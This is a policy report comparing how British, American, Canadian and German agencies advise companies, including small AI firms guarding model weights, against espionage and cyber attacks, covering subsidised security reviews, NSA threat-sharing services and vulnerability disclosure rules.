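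Companies can still come to depend on a free service. Calderone had been sending organisations with small budgets to CISA's assessments, and he publicly apologised to those he had recently advised to use them. Some may find help elsewhere. He mentioned Project Watershed 250, which has begun offering free vulnerability assessments and red-team exercises to water utilities in Texas and plans to expand nationally. A large company can hire a testing firm and get a contractual right to the work, which users of CISA's free services do not have.

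The remaining services could change too. In October 2026 CISA published a strategy with a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the old waiting times still apply, a company that requests a Risk and Vulnerability Assessment now could still be waiting for it when the review ends.

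## Britain's Secure Innovation guidance and subsidised reviews

Britain's Secure Innovation programme advises small technology firms and needs fewer officials than CISA's testing, which has waiting lists partly because CISA's own staff do the work. NPSA and NCSC publish one set of guidance, an online questionnaire turns it into a plan for each firm, and private consultants visit firms that want closer attention. The programme focuses on the theft of ideas and technology by foreign states and by competitors those states support.

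NCSC and the predecessor of NPSA drew up the guidance in consultation with young technology companies, according to Counter Terror Business' *Startups offered help to keep innovations secure*. In October 2024 it became a joint campaign of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each country now has its own version, as NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024) explains. ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024) lists consistent advice for firms that work in several of these countries as one of the benefits.

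### What the guidance recommends

The British booklet from NPSA is short, practical and written for founders. A reader might, for example, run a 20-person start-up in Bristol that has trained an AI model to design battery materials. The company rents computers from a cloud provider, shares an office building with other firms and is looking for investors.

The start-up begins by making one board member responsible for security. In a firm this small, that will probably be a founder who already has other roles. Choosing a board member still matters because the board decides which investors to accept and which markets to enter, and an outside IT contractor would not take part in those decisions.

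The founder then lists the assets the firm could not survive without. These can include people and knowledge as well as equipment and intellectual property. The start-up might list its model weights, the laboratory measurements it used for training, and two researchers who remember which experiments failed. For each asset, the founder considers who might want it, how likely an attack is and what the loss would do to the business. NPSA accepts that a small company cannot protect everything against every threat, so the founder uses this list to decide where to spend money.

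The next step is to put barriers around each of those assets. The start-up could let only three of its 20 employees download the weights, and keep a backup separate from its main system. The backup needs the same limits because it is a second copy that a thief could steal. Elsewhere the firm needs basic protections, such as prompt software updates, strong passwords with a second login step, and a way to wipe a lost laptop. Because it shares a building, it should also work out which parts of the network it controls and can trust.

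In a separate section on partners and investors, NPSA advises founders to decide why they want a partner, check who that partner is, limit what they share and write protections into the contract. Its example is a British engineering company that accepted a takeover offer from overseas and agreed to hand over technology and training before the sale closed. Two years later the buyer had not completed the purchase. By then the company had lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its links with the buyer, and it was close to insolvency.

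If an investor asks the Bristol start-up for a copy of its model to evaluate, the founders could run the investor's test problems themselves and send back only the answers. The government may also review the deal, because it has legal powers to screen investments that could threaten national security.

As the team grows, the founders can no longer rely on knowing everyone personally. NPSA recommends matching checks to the risk of each role. These can cover a candidate's identity, work history, finances and criminal record. The start-up would check the three people who can download the weights more thoroughly than a sales assistant, and it would apply the same approach to contractors. As a warning, the booklet describes a Chinese wind turbine maker that recruited an employee of an American supplier to copy the supplier's source code. The supplier lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value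 and almost 700 jobs.

Travel adds other risks. Some countries' laws let the government read data that a visitor stores there or sends through local networks. An engineer from the start-up who goes to a conference abroad should therefore take a laptop without the weights on it. The firm may also need an export licence, which can cover technical knowledge as well as goods.

In the last part of the booklet, NPSA suggests that a firm assume someone will breach its defences, and write down in advance whom to call, who takes urgent decisions and who keeps a record of the incident. The firm should also watch for unusual activity on its computers and by its staff. In one American case, an employee of an agricultural technology company allegedly resigned, copied its intellectual property to a memory card and bought a one-way ticket to China. Officials stopped him before he boarded. NPSA thinks good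 monitoring could have flagged his behaviour.

For the start-up, that might mean an automatic alert whenever anyone copies the weights, and a rule about who may shut down an account at night. It has nobody to monitor its systems overnight, so much depends on staff who are willing to report concerns. In another of the booklet's cases, criminals offered a Tesla employee money to install malicious software at a factory, and the plan failed because the employee reported it.

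Most of this advice is cheap to follow and hard to argue with, but it is general. The booklet recommends limiting access to important assets without specifying how strong the limits must be or which attackers they would stop. It also doesn't address a problem particular to AI companies, which is that researchers often need daily access to the model weights a spy would want.

### The online action plan

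NPSA and NCSC launched the questionnaire in April 2024. According to Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan*, it has 25 questions, takes five to ten minutes and produces a list of actions based on the firm's answers. The tool is mainly for technology firms with up to 50 employees, but anyone can use it.

By late October 2024 more than 500 British companies had created a plan. That is close to the 570 American site surveys of fiscal year 2011, and it took about six months and required no visits. But ten minutes of questions cannot go as deep as a site survey and, as with CISA's questionnaires, the result depends on what the person answering knows. The count also covers every company that completed the questionnaire, including any that never acted on the result.

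### How a Security Review works

Firms that want someone to look at their premises can apply for a Secure Innovation Security Review. The government opened the scheme in July 2025 with up to 500 places, after a pilot in 2023. Under the current terms, set out in Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, a review costs £3,000, of which the firm pays £500 and the government pays the rest. The firm also gets a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic cyber security.

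Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, checks the application and sends successful firms a list of approved reviewers. The firm picks one, completes the preparatory work for the action plan and hosts the reviewer for a site visit. The reviewer assesses six subjects:

- how the firm governs its security
- security culture
- risk management
- cyber security
- suppliers and partners
- incident management

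The reviewer then writes a report with recommendations, which the firm signs off. After six months the reviewer returns to find out what has improved, according to the UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*.

The reviewers are private professionals with a recognised qualification in security engineering, protective security or cyber security. They must also take training from NPSA and NCSC and pass a test on the scheme. The two agencies write the framework, but the reviewers do the travelling and write the reports, so the agencies can supervise hundreds of visits with limited staff.

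The arrangement falls between a government adviser and a consultant. The firm chooses the reviewer, but the state decides what the review covers, pays five-sixths of the bill and sees the result. Innovate UK promises to keep the report confidential and share it only with selected people in the agency, the business department, NPSA and NCSC. NPSA and NCSC belong to intelligence services, so a founder who does not want such a service to read about the firm's weaknesses would have to pay a consultant the full price.

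Using private reviewers also has drawbacks. A reviewer can explain how foreign states tend to operate, but probably cannot tell a firm what MI5 knows about a particular plot against it. Some reviewers may hope to sell the firm more work, which gives them a reason to find problems. Reviewers also conduct the six-month follow-up on their own recommendations, and one who wants good results has little reason to question a client's claim to have made every change.

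The price limits how deep a review can go. The £3,000 includes value added tax, which leaves about £2,500 for the work. At an assumed rate of £800 a day, that pays for roughly three days of preparation, visiting, writing and follow-up. Innovate UK describes the result as a high-level assessment. The review does not include penetration testing, for which NCSC keeps a separate list of approved companies, and the £3,000 does not cover the changes the reviewer recommends.

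Firms do not receive a certificate or a logo either. Innovate UK explains that nobody tests or audits whether firms have followed the advice, so a logo could mislead customers. A firm may still mention the review to show its commitment to security, and a customer might easily read too much into that.

### Take-up and results

The first round was due to run until March 2026, according to *Funding for Secure Innovation Security Reviews* (2025), and offered places in order of application. On 8 January 2026, three weeks before applications closed, the accountancy and advisory firm Moore Kingston Smith was still advertising in *Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme* (2026) that it was an approved reviewer. The 500 places had therefore probably not run out after six months, which could be due to slow publicity as much as weak demand.

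A new round opened on 23 October 2026 and closes on 31 January 2027, with more than 300 grants available. Innovate UK plans to continue the scheme until 2029 and support up to 1,000 organisations. 1,000 grants of £2,500 would cost the government £2.5 million, plus administration. By comparison, organisations earned a record 55,995 Cyber Essentials certificates in a single year, according to DSIT (2026), the science and technology department's cyber security newsletter.

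Innovate UK's terms for the new round do not include the number of firms that completed a review in the first round. Calculating uptake, the share of companies offered a service that accept it, would also require the number of eligible firms that knew about the offer, because the scheme is open to any eligible firm that hears about it.

The published evidence on results comes mainly from the 2023 pilot. Afterwards, 98 percent of participants said they knew enough to identify the threats to their business, and the same share committed to doing more about security. 89 percent thought £500 was good value, according to techUK's *Launch of the Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme* (2025). These figures suggest that participants liked the service, but they do not show that participants' security improved, since people who have just had expert advice will usually say they understand the subject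 better and intend to act.

The government appears to have confused the pilot's main figure when it launched the scheme. In the press release, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that 98 percent of businesses lacked the knowledge to identify security threats. The same release gives 98 percent as the share of pilot participants who felt they had that knowledge after their review. Jarvis may have been citing another survey, but a mix-up looks more likely.

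Individual success stories deserve even more caution because many are promotional. Business West's *Why Every Business Should Consider a Secure Innovation Security Review* describes the experience of Intanify, which helps clients manage intangible assets such as intellectual property. After its review, Intanify introduced secure connections for remote workers, a more detailed list of risks and monthly security meetings. It credits the review's report with helping it win a large American law firm as a client. Business West helps deliver the scheme, as it announced in *Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme for UK Tech Startups Launched*, so it has an interest in attracting applicants.

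Intanify already had strong cyber protection and wanted outside confirmation of it. *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement* reports that other participants told Business West they hoped to reassure customers and investors. This is a sensible reason to buy a review, but it tends to attract firms that already take security seriously. The rules strengthen this selection effect because applicants must be willing to spend staff time, and possibly money, on improving their security.

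The firms that most need help may never apply for it. According to NPSA figures in the launch announcement, 39 percent of companies have only one protective security or cyber measure, and 55 percent do not screen new staff before hiring them.

Better evidence may later come from the questionnaires that Innovate UK and its partners collect from participants and intend to use to assess changes in behaviour. With answers from before the review and six months after it, the government could publish the share of firms that carried out each recommendation. It could also follow eligible firms that applied after the money ran out. They would make a fairer comparison than firms that never applied, although late applicants may be less organised in other ways too.

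### When advice becomes a condition of funding

Britain can make the same guidance less voluntary without passing a law, by attaching it to public funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious scientific projects, some of them at start-ups. ARIA's *Secure Innovation & Trusted Research Guidance* requires every company it funds to "take reasonable account" of the Secure Innovation advice.

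ARIA sorts the advice into levels. The "fundamental actions" include naming a board member responsible for security, listing critical assets, putting security on the risk register, completing the action plan and earning Cyber Essentials within six months. Background checks on investors, screening of new staff and a travel policy are only "strongly advised".

This order makes the condition easy to check, but it may not put the most important measures first. A company can satisfy most of the fundamental actions by producing a name, a list or a completed form. If a foreign state wanted to place someone inside the Bristol start-up, screening new staff would probably do more to stop it than adding another entry to the risk register.

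The wording is also loose enough that a company could plausibly claim to have taken reasonable account of a measure it considered and rejected for a good reason, and ARIA tells recipients to use their own judgment. Only Cyber Essentials comes with both a deadline and a certificate from outside the company. Even so, a company that wants another grant has more reason to take the advice seriously than one that simply downloaded the booklet.

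### Which AI companies the scheme fits

AI is one of the eligible fields, so an AI company can apply for a review if it is registered and trades in Britain and employs fewer than 250 people. The scheme therefore suits university spin-outs, firms that build products on other companies' models, and small laboratories, like the one in Bristol, that train specialised models. Many of these companies have no security staff, so three days of an expert's time could reveal serious gaps in their security.

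Frontier AI developers employ far more people than the scheme's limit of 250, but raising the limit would not make the scheme suitable for them. Innovate UK's case for protecting small companies is that states weigh risks against benefits when they choose a target, so a firm is less likely to be attacked if it is harder to steal from and more likely to notice a theft. This works best when the attacker can find something similar elsewhere. A state that wants battery designs can choose from many laboratories, but only a few companies have frontier model weights, so a state that wants those can justify a long and expensive operation. Better locks and staff checks would still help, but they might only delay the theft.

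A frontier developer's security team should also already know most of what a reviewer would tell it. The scheme doesn't offer government intelligence or tests by specialists who can imitate a foreign intelligence service. A funding condition like ARIA's would have little effect on a company that raises billions of dollars from private investors.

The scheme could still help such a company indirectly. A frontier developer may depend on small British suppliers, for example to prepare training data or write software, and a spy might find it easier to get in through one of them. Those suppliers can apply for a review if they work in an eligible field.

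The size limit also means that a successful AI start-up can no longer apply once it hires its 250th employee, which may be just when its model becomes valuable enough for a foreign state to make a serious attempt to steal it.

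## Intelligence agencies as security advisers to companies

A start-up that outgrows Britain's subsidised reviews can pay for its own, but it cannot easily buy advance warning that a foreign state plans to steal from it. An intelligence agency sometimes hears attackers planning their next attack, whereas a good security firm seldom does, though it learns a lot from attacks on its other clients.

Bailey Bickley, who runs the defence-industry work of NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told ClearanceJobs that the agency has unusual insight into foreign states' plans and capabilities but "rightly" does not see how those states target networks inside the United States. NSA may therefore know about a planned break-in but not whether it worked. The targeted company may notice odd traffic and be unable to tell who is behind it.

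### How a warning reaches a company

Suppose NSA intercepts messages in which hackers working for a foreign state discuss the imaginary data centre, which now stores drawings for a maker of military antennas. The hackers plan to get in through a flaw in the data centre's remote-access software. They mention a server they have rented for the job and the official who wants the drawings by the end of the month.

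NSA first has to decide whether to tell anyone. If the data centre blocks the rented server an hour after the hackers mention it, they may guess that someone is reading their messages and change how they communicate. NSA would then lose its warnings about other targets too. It could wait until a security firm spots the same server attacking someone else, which would give it an innocent explanation for knowing the address, but waiting also gives the hackers more time.

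The NSA may warn other companies before it warns the data centre. Morgan Adamski, who then ran the NSA centre, said in SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos* that her staff chose which companies to tell based on their capabilities, insights and customers. A large internet provider can block the server for all its customers, so telling the provider protects more people than telling one data centre. But the data centre might then never learn that it was a target, and would have no reason to check whether the hackers had already broken in.

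Next, NSA removes whatever could expose the source. Staff pick out the parts a company can act on and lower their classification as far as possible. The data centre's version might look like this.

| What NSA knows | What the data centre might hear |
|---|---|
| The hackers want the antenna drawings | Foreign hackers are targeting defence suppliers |
| They plan to use a flaw in the remote-access software | Update that software now |
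| They have rented a particular server | Block this address |
| An official wants the drawings by the end of the month | Nothing |

The security manager can update the software and block the address in an afternoon, but the missing details would have helped with harder decisions. A manager who knew the hackers wanted the drawings could move those files to a computer with no internet connection. One who knew about the deadline would have reason to expect the hackers to try another route when the first one failed.

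NSA could give the full account to a data centre employee with a security clearance, if there is one. That person would probably have to hear it in a secure room and could not repeat it to colleagues without clearances, who may include the engineers who run the software. The company might therefore be able to do little with the information.

The NSA centre shares some classified information, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but much of its work involves no secrets. Its staff talk to companies on ordinary services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Adamski said that information used to take weeks or months to reach companies, partly because NSA passed it through other agencies, and now took minutes or hours. This is her own estimate, and it probably counts only the time after analysts have understood what they intercepted.

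Finally, the company has to act. NSA (2024) describes a case in which the agency found known software flaws at several contractors that carry cargo for the military, and saw hackers trying to exploit them. The contractors replied within hours that they had fixed the flaws and that nobody had got in. It helped that the agency had warned them about specific flaws they could fix.

Other warnings are harder to use. Bickley says small companies often think their work is too unimportant for China to target. One small contractor she visited makes specialist radio equipment for troops in remote places. The owner of a company like that may need convincing before acting on a warning, and NSA may have removed the facts that would convince them.

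### Where the adviser sits

The adviser's parent agency affects both what a company can learn and what it risks by asking.

| Design | Examples | Likely to know most about | Main worry for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a domestic security service | NPSA in MI5; the outreach arm of ASIO, Australia's security service | Spies and their recruits inside the country | The service may take an interest in the company's own staff |
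| Part of a signals intelligence agency | NCSC in GCHQ; the NSA centre | Foreign hackers' plans and tools | The agency also exploits software flaws |
| Police outreach | FBI | Suspects and open cases | What the company reveals may become evidence |

A domestic security service would be more likely than a signals agency to find out that a foreign service was trying to recruit a data centre engineer, while a signals agency would be more likely to find out about a planned break-in. A company that fears both therefore benefits from advisers who talk to each other, as NPSA and NCSC do in the Secure Innovation campaign.

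The FBI can also question suspects and make arrests, which the British advisers cannot. But an investigator may have different priorities from a victim. If the hackers got into the data centre, its manager would want them out at once, whereas an agent might prefer to watch them for a week to learn who they are.

Germany divides the work of advising companies between BfV, BSI and other bodies, which also work with industry associations. A separate civilian adviser such as BSI or CISA has less of a conflict of interest than an intelligence agency, but it depends on the intelligence agencies for secret information and may receive it later than they do.

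An adviser outside the intelligence agencies can also have information that companies cannot buy. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, which does forensic work, shares threat data with more than 1,300 defence contractors. Much of this data comes from contractors' own reports of attacks. Kalka, the centre's director of industry collaboration, says in *Securing the Defense Ecosystem* that 95 percent of the centre's threat data is not commercially available. In fiscal year 2025 the centre sent out 1,260 reports on cyber threats.

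### What NSA offers defence contractors

NSA's services are free to any company that has a Pentagon contract, works for another company that does, or has access to the Pentagon's non-public information. The imaginary data centre qualifies because of the antenna drawings. The Pentagon pays for the services, and commercial firms help run them. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* lists four services, and a company can take one or all of them.

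- **Protective DNS** checks each website address that an employee's computer looks up, and blocks the known malicious ones. The list combines commercial data with about 100 entries a week from NSA and its partners.
- **Attack surface management** looks for weaknesses in the company's internet-facing systems. It resembles CISA's scanning, but NSA also uses intelligence about what hackers are currently exploiting.
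- **Threat intelligence collaboration** gives the company's analysts a private channel to NSA, where they receive warnings and can ask questions.
- **Continuous autonomous penetration testing** lets a small company run automated attacks on its own internal network, then repeat them to check that its repairs worked.

By NSA's count, the centre grew from one industry partner when it began to more than 1,300 in fiscal year 2024. In 2026 the agency's executive director, Darren Turner, said it was working with 1,900 private organisations, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*. Some of these partners are large technology firms that only exchange information and don't use the four services. NSA put enrolment in the services at 1,000 companies in fiscal year 2024.

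That is still a tiny part of the industry. Bickley told MeriTalk that there were about 300,000 defence companies, which would mean roughly a third of one percent had enrolled. NSA's annual report puts the total at more than 100,000, which would mean about 1% had.

NSA's intelligence seems to add something to the commercial lists. The programme blocked 3.4 million threats for a group of more than 20 companies that supply American forces in Europe, and 3.2 million of those blocks came from NSA's own entries. These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because one infected computer may try the same address thousands of times. They also don't show how many of the addresses a commercial service would have blocked on its own.

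The penetration tests need no secret intelligence. They run on software from Horizon3.ai, a company that sells the same kind of test commercially. Bickley reported the first results in August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025), the tests found 50,000 weaknesses at 200 contractors, and the contractors fixed more than 70 percent of them. At one research company, the software took five minutes to reach three million files, some of them about nuclear-powered submarines.

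For a small contractor, this may be worth more than a secret warning. Bickley said that Chinese hackers still prefer to get in through publicly known flaws that the victim has not patched. A company with 250 weaknesses can start fixing them without secret intelligence. The agency's intelligence is more useful to a company that has already fixed the ordinary problems and still expects an attack.

The centre's future capacity is uncertain. The Record reports that there was an almost year-long gap in NSA's leadership and that thousands of career staff left under pressure to shrink the workforce. NSA has since chosen a permanent head for the centre, Bruce Jones. It is unclear how many of those who left advised companies, but the number of partners kept rising, so each may now get less attention.

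### What Canadian intelligence may tell companies

In some countries the law has limited these warnings as much as secrecy has. Until 2024, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) could not share secret information with a company just to help it protect itself. It could give only general, unclassified briefings, unless it expected that saying more would reduce a specific threat or bring in new intelligence.

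Parliament changed this in 2024 with Bill C-70, a law against foreign interference. CSIS may now disclose information to build "resiliency" against threats, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to CSIS Act Disclosure Authorities*. In the official example, CSIS can now give a politician in an Arctic territory classified details of how and why a foreign state is targeting them. Before the change, it could have offered only general advice.

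A company could benefit in the same way. Suppose a foreign state is using a Canadian investment company and an engineer at a Canadian firm to get the firm's battery designs. CSIS could now tell the firm that the state wants the designs and tends to work through investors and employees. It still could not name the investor or the engineer under the new power, which excludes the names of Canadian companies and personal information about Canadians or anyone else in Canada.

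CSIS would need the approval of the Minister of Public Safety to name the engineer. The minister must conclude that the disclosure is essential in the public interest and that this interest clearly outweighs any loss of privacy, and CSIS must report the disclosure to an independent review agency. Seeking approval could delay the detail the firm most needs. But there is a good reason for the rule, because if CSIS were wrong, the engineer could lose their job over a secret accusation they had no chance to answer.

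The new power is also limited because it allows CSIS to share information but does not require it to. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025) describe the aim as more frequent sharing, but a company has no right to a warning, even if CSIS has information about it.

### Agencies that also exploit software flaws

NCSC helps companies fix weaknesses in their software, but its parent, GCHQ, sometimes keeps weaknesses secret so that it can use them for spying. GCHQ (2018) admitted this when it first published its rules for deciding which flaws to disclose. A data centre manager could follow all of NCSC's advice and still be using software with a flaw that GCHQ knows about but the software's maker does not, and a hostile state might find the same flaw.

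Ian Levy, then NCSC's technical director, replied that separating the two bodies would make this worse. He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that the intelligence agencies would look for flaws anyway, and that an independent NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in how they were handled. This argument is reasonable if NCSC often wins these internal debates, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

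Under the British rules, GCHQ discloses software flaws by default. A technical panel and then a board consider any case for keeping one secret, and the head of the NCSC reviews it. Officials reconsider each decision within 12 months, or sooner if they get new evidence, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. Twelve months is still a long time for a company to run software with a flaw that GCHQ knows about. Since December 2022, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is independent of GCHQ, has also had a statutory role in overseeing the process, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.

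The process does not cover every flaw. NCSC promises to disclose any flaw that a company or researcher reports to it, so nobody who reports one should have to worry that GCHQ will keep it for spying. Kevin Townsend of SecurityWeek confirmed this exemption. Flaws that Britain and the United States share with each other are also exempt, but SecurityWeek found that neither country considers disclosing what the other has passed on.

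Technology companies wanted a wider group to make the decisions. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* welcomed the rules but objected that nearly all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence community. The commissioner's later oversight role partly addresses this objection, but checking decisions gives the commissioner less influence than voting on them would.

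The United States has similar rules and has published a few numbers. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which they had first considered in earlier years, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The intelligence agencies do not track how many of the 39 the makers fixed. The government gives the number of flaws submitted for review only in a classified report to Congress, so the public cannot work out what share it keeps secret. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* adds that the public figures should go back to 2018, but the government had released only one year's.

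These rules date from a time when flaws were harder to find. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that AI will uncover so many that the United States has to change how it decides which ones to keep secret. If AI tools let several states find the same flaw within weeks, secrecy would protect companies less and give the agency a shorter advantage.

### What the agency learns about the company

An adviser who visits a company's site learns who works there, what the company makes and which foreign partners it deals with. This information may also be useful to the adviser's colleagues at the intelligence agency.

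The agencies are open about wanting information in return. Adamski said companies gave NSA leads on foreign hackers, and the agency says tips from industry helped it discover a group that was probing defence contractors. Canada's 2024 law kept CSIS's older power to disclose information in exchange for new intelligence, known as "give to get". The new power's limits on personal information apply to what CSIS tells a company, so they don't stop a worried manager from giving CSIS an employee's name.

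NSA responds that companies take part voluntarily. It signs a non-disclosure agreement with each partner, and partners have no duty to report incidents to the centre. However, most Pentagon contracts already require contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours through another channel. A non-disclosure agreement can keep information from competitors and still let the agency use it, so a careful company would ask about both disclosure and use.

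Foreign customers might object even if the company is satisfied. A European bank that stores records with an American cloud provider may not like the provider's engineers talking to NSA, whose main job is to spy on foreigners. NSA built its centre in an ordinary business park, outside its secure perimeter, to make it more open to industry. The location makes visits easier but probably wouldn't reassure the bank. The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center shares companies' reports anonymously unless they waive that protection, which hides a contractor's name from its competitors but not from the government. A company can avoid the problem completely only by reading the published guidance and telling the agency nothing.

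### Whether companies can check and use the advice

A manager who doubts a consultant's finding can ask for the evidence or hire a second consultant, but can usually do neither when an intelligence agency's warning is based on secret information. Technical warnings are the easiest to check. If the agency identifies a server used by hackers, a data centre's staff can search their own records for it. If the agency warns that an unnamed employee may be working for a foreign state, the manager can look for suspicious behaviour, but finding none would not show that the agency was wrong.

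Even when an intelligence agency discloses a flaw, companies can find it hard to judge how quickly the agency warns them. When GCHQ told Microsoft about a powerful flaw, Lawfare pointed out that the agency might have reported the flaw as soon as it found it, used it until an opponent captured it, or caught someone else using it. The advice to fix the flaw was sound whichever of these had happened.

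Most of the evidence that recipients find the help useful comes from the agencies. In May 2024, NSA published small contractors' accounts of how its services had helped them (NSA, 2024), but it chose whom to feature. The volume of contact is better evidence. The centre recorded about 35,000 exchanges between analysts in fiscal year 2024, or roughly one every two weeks for each partner. Companies would probably not keep talking to the centre this often if they learned nothing, although a few large partners may account for most of the exchanges.

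NSA could survey every company that received a warning, asking whether it understood the message, what it did in response and how long that took. The survey would be most useful if companies that ignored the warning also answered. NSA already has more than 800 channels for talking to its partners, so the survey would not cost much.

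## Germany's partnership between security agencies and industry associations

The NSA deals with its partner companies directly. German agencies also work directly with some companies, but they rely on industry associations to pass their advice on to the rest of the economy.

Germans call this field *Wirtschaftsschutz*, or economic protection. The federal government first defined it officially in March 2026, in its *Nationale Wirtschaftsschutzstrategie*, as state support that helps companies protect their supply chains, research and development from physical and digital threats, especially espionage and sabotage. Companies remain responsible for their own security, and the agencies offer what the strategy calls "help for self-help".

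### Who takes part

The main partnership is the Initiative Wirtschaftsschutz, which began in 2016, according to *Counterintelligence, Economic Security and Security of Classified Material* by the federal interior ministry (BMI). The ministry coordinates the initiative.

| Member | What it is | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| BfV | Domestic intelligence service | Warnings about spies and saboteurs, and discussion groups for particular industries |
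| BND | Foreign intelligence service | Knowledge of threats from abroad |
| BKA | Federal criminal police | Knowledge of criminal groups and their methods |
| BSI | Cyber security agency | Technical guidance and, in serious cases, staff who help restore a company's systems |
| BBK | Civil protection agency | Advice on preparing for disasters and crises |
| BDI | Federation of industry associations | A route to manufacturers through their own associations |
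| DIHK | Umbrella body of the chambers of commerce | A route to local businesses of every kind |
| VSW | Association for corporate security | Contact with companies' security managers |
| BDSW | Association of security service firms | Contact with the firms that sell protection |

Bitkom, the digital industry association, works with the same agencies, though it is not one of the four associations in the table. It helped BSI found a separate network, the Alliance for Cyber Security, in 2012, and agreed with BfV in 2016 to work together on protecting know-how.

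The associations have interests of their own. BDSW's members earn money when companies worry about security. VSW passes on the government's advice but also lobbies the government. In August 2026, for example, VSW-Bundesverband's *Staatlicher Geheimschutz 2030* (2026) urged the economics ministry to modernise the rules for protecting state secrets. Such lobbying can help officials learn what companies find unworkable, but an association may also play down advice that would cost its members money.

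### How a warning travels, and a question comes back

In a hypothetical case, an industrial sensor maker near Stuttgart has 80 employees and no security manager. BfV discovers that a foreign intelligence service is posing as a consultancy and paying German engineers for "market reports" about their employers' products.

BfV publishes a security notice for companies and sends it to the associations. BDI forwards it to the association for the sensor maker's industry. Someone there cuts the notice from three pages about foreign intelligence methods to a short newsletter item, which advises firms to ask their staff to report any offer of money for product information. The sensor maker's managing director reads the item two weeks later and mentions it at a staff meeting.

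An engineer then tells the managing director that he has received such an offer. She does not know which agency to contact, so she calls someone she knows at the local chamber of commerce. The chamber puts her in touch with the domestic intelligence office of her state, Baden-Württemberg, which passes the details to BfV. BfV may find that the same consultancy has approached three other firms, and can then improve its notice. She will probably receive only general advice in return.

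The associations made this exchange possible. The industry association knew who made sensors, and the managing director trusted a newsletter she already read and a contact she had already met. She also learned from the newsletter what to do, which she might not have learned from a description of foreign intelligence methods.

Each extra step also takes time. A two-week delay matters little for a warning about a technique that spies will use for years, but a great deal for one about a server that hackers will abandon the next day. The German government plans to examine how warnings and alerts reach companies, so that information spreads faster in an emergency.

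A notice sent to thousands of firms will probably also reach the foreign intelligence service, so BfV may have to leave out the fake consultancy's name. It could tell a single company more in private.

The example is also optimistic, because the system usually misses firms like the sensor maker. German law makes most businesses members of a local chamber, so in principle few are completely out of reach. But the government admits in its strategy that economic protection has so far reached almost only companies with someone responsible for security, and that a very large part of the economy has no such person. The government had launched the initiative to protect small and medium-sized companies in particular, according to Wirtschaft Digital BW's *Economic protection initiative*, but after ten years it had mostly failed to reach them.

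### Federal advice, state offices and the Alliance for Cyber Security

A company can also contact BfV directly, rather than through an association, using its central contact point for businesses. A firm that suspects an employee of spying has a good reason to do this. Unlike the German police, BfV is not required to investigate when it learns of a possible crime, so it can advise the firm in confidence without starting a criminal case.

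Few companies seem to have used this option in the past. In a Bitkom survey from sometime between 2012 and 2018, 84 percent of the companies that involved the authorities went to the police, 15 percent to BSI, and only 3 percent to the domestic intelligence services. Many of these cases may have been ordinary theft, for which the police were the right choice.

Each of Germany's 16 states has its own domestic intelligence authority and criminal police, which are closer to local firms than the federal agencies in Cologne, Bonn or Wiesbaden are. Bitkom works with the criminal police of six states on cybercrime, according to its *Cyber-Sicherheit aktiv gestalten* (2023). Baden-Württemberg has its own cyber security agency and signed a cooperation agreement with BSI in July 2025, according to Euro Security's *Cyber security at federal and state level* (2025). But a company with factories in three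 states could end up dealing with three sets of state officials as well as the federal agencies. The interior ministry is considering a single national contact point for all questions about economic protection, and ways to shorten waiting times.

The Alliance for Cyber Security is BSI's platform for sharing information and experience about cyber security. It suits a company that wants to know how others handle backups or a new software flaw, but not one that suspects a particular engineer. BSI's *Step 3*, an undated guide, puts the Alliance's membership at 8,309, up from just over 2,300 in August 2017. Even if every member were a company, that would be less than 0.3 percent of Germany's more than three million businesses. Joining takes little effort, so the membership figure does not measure how many members use the advice.

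Companies with fewer than 50 employees can get a separate check, which resembles Britain's subsidised reviews but is much shorter. A private IT provider interviews the company for one to two hours about 27 requirements. The company gets a score, a list of recommended changes sorted by urgency, and a note of any public funding that could pay for them.

### What Bitkom's survey measures

The best-known figures on economic protection come from Bitkom's yearly survey. For *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned managers at 1,003 companies with at least 10 employees and a yearly turnover of at least €1 million. The interviews took place between April and June, and the questions covered the previous 12 months. The table also includes results from *Wirtschaftsschutz 2025* (2025) and the survey from the year before that.

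| Result | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies sure they had suffered theft, espionage or sabotage | 81% | 87% | 67% |
| Companies that only suspected it | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| Estimated damage, in billions of euros | 266.6 | 289.2 | 211.0 to 270.8 |
| Affected companies that traced an attack to a foreign intelligence service | 20% | 28% | 37% |
| Companies with findings about the attacker or origin that got information from authorities | 24% | 35% | 50% |

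In 2026, 52 percent of affected companies traced at least one attack to China, and 49 percent to Russia. Criminals also work from both countries, so not all of these attacks came from the two governments.

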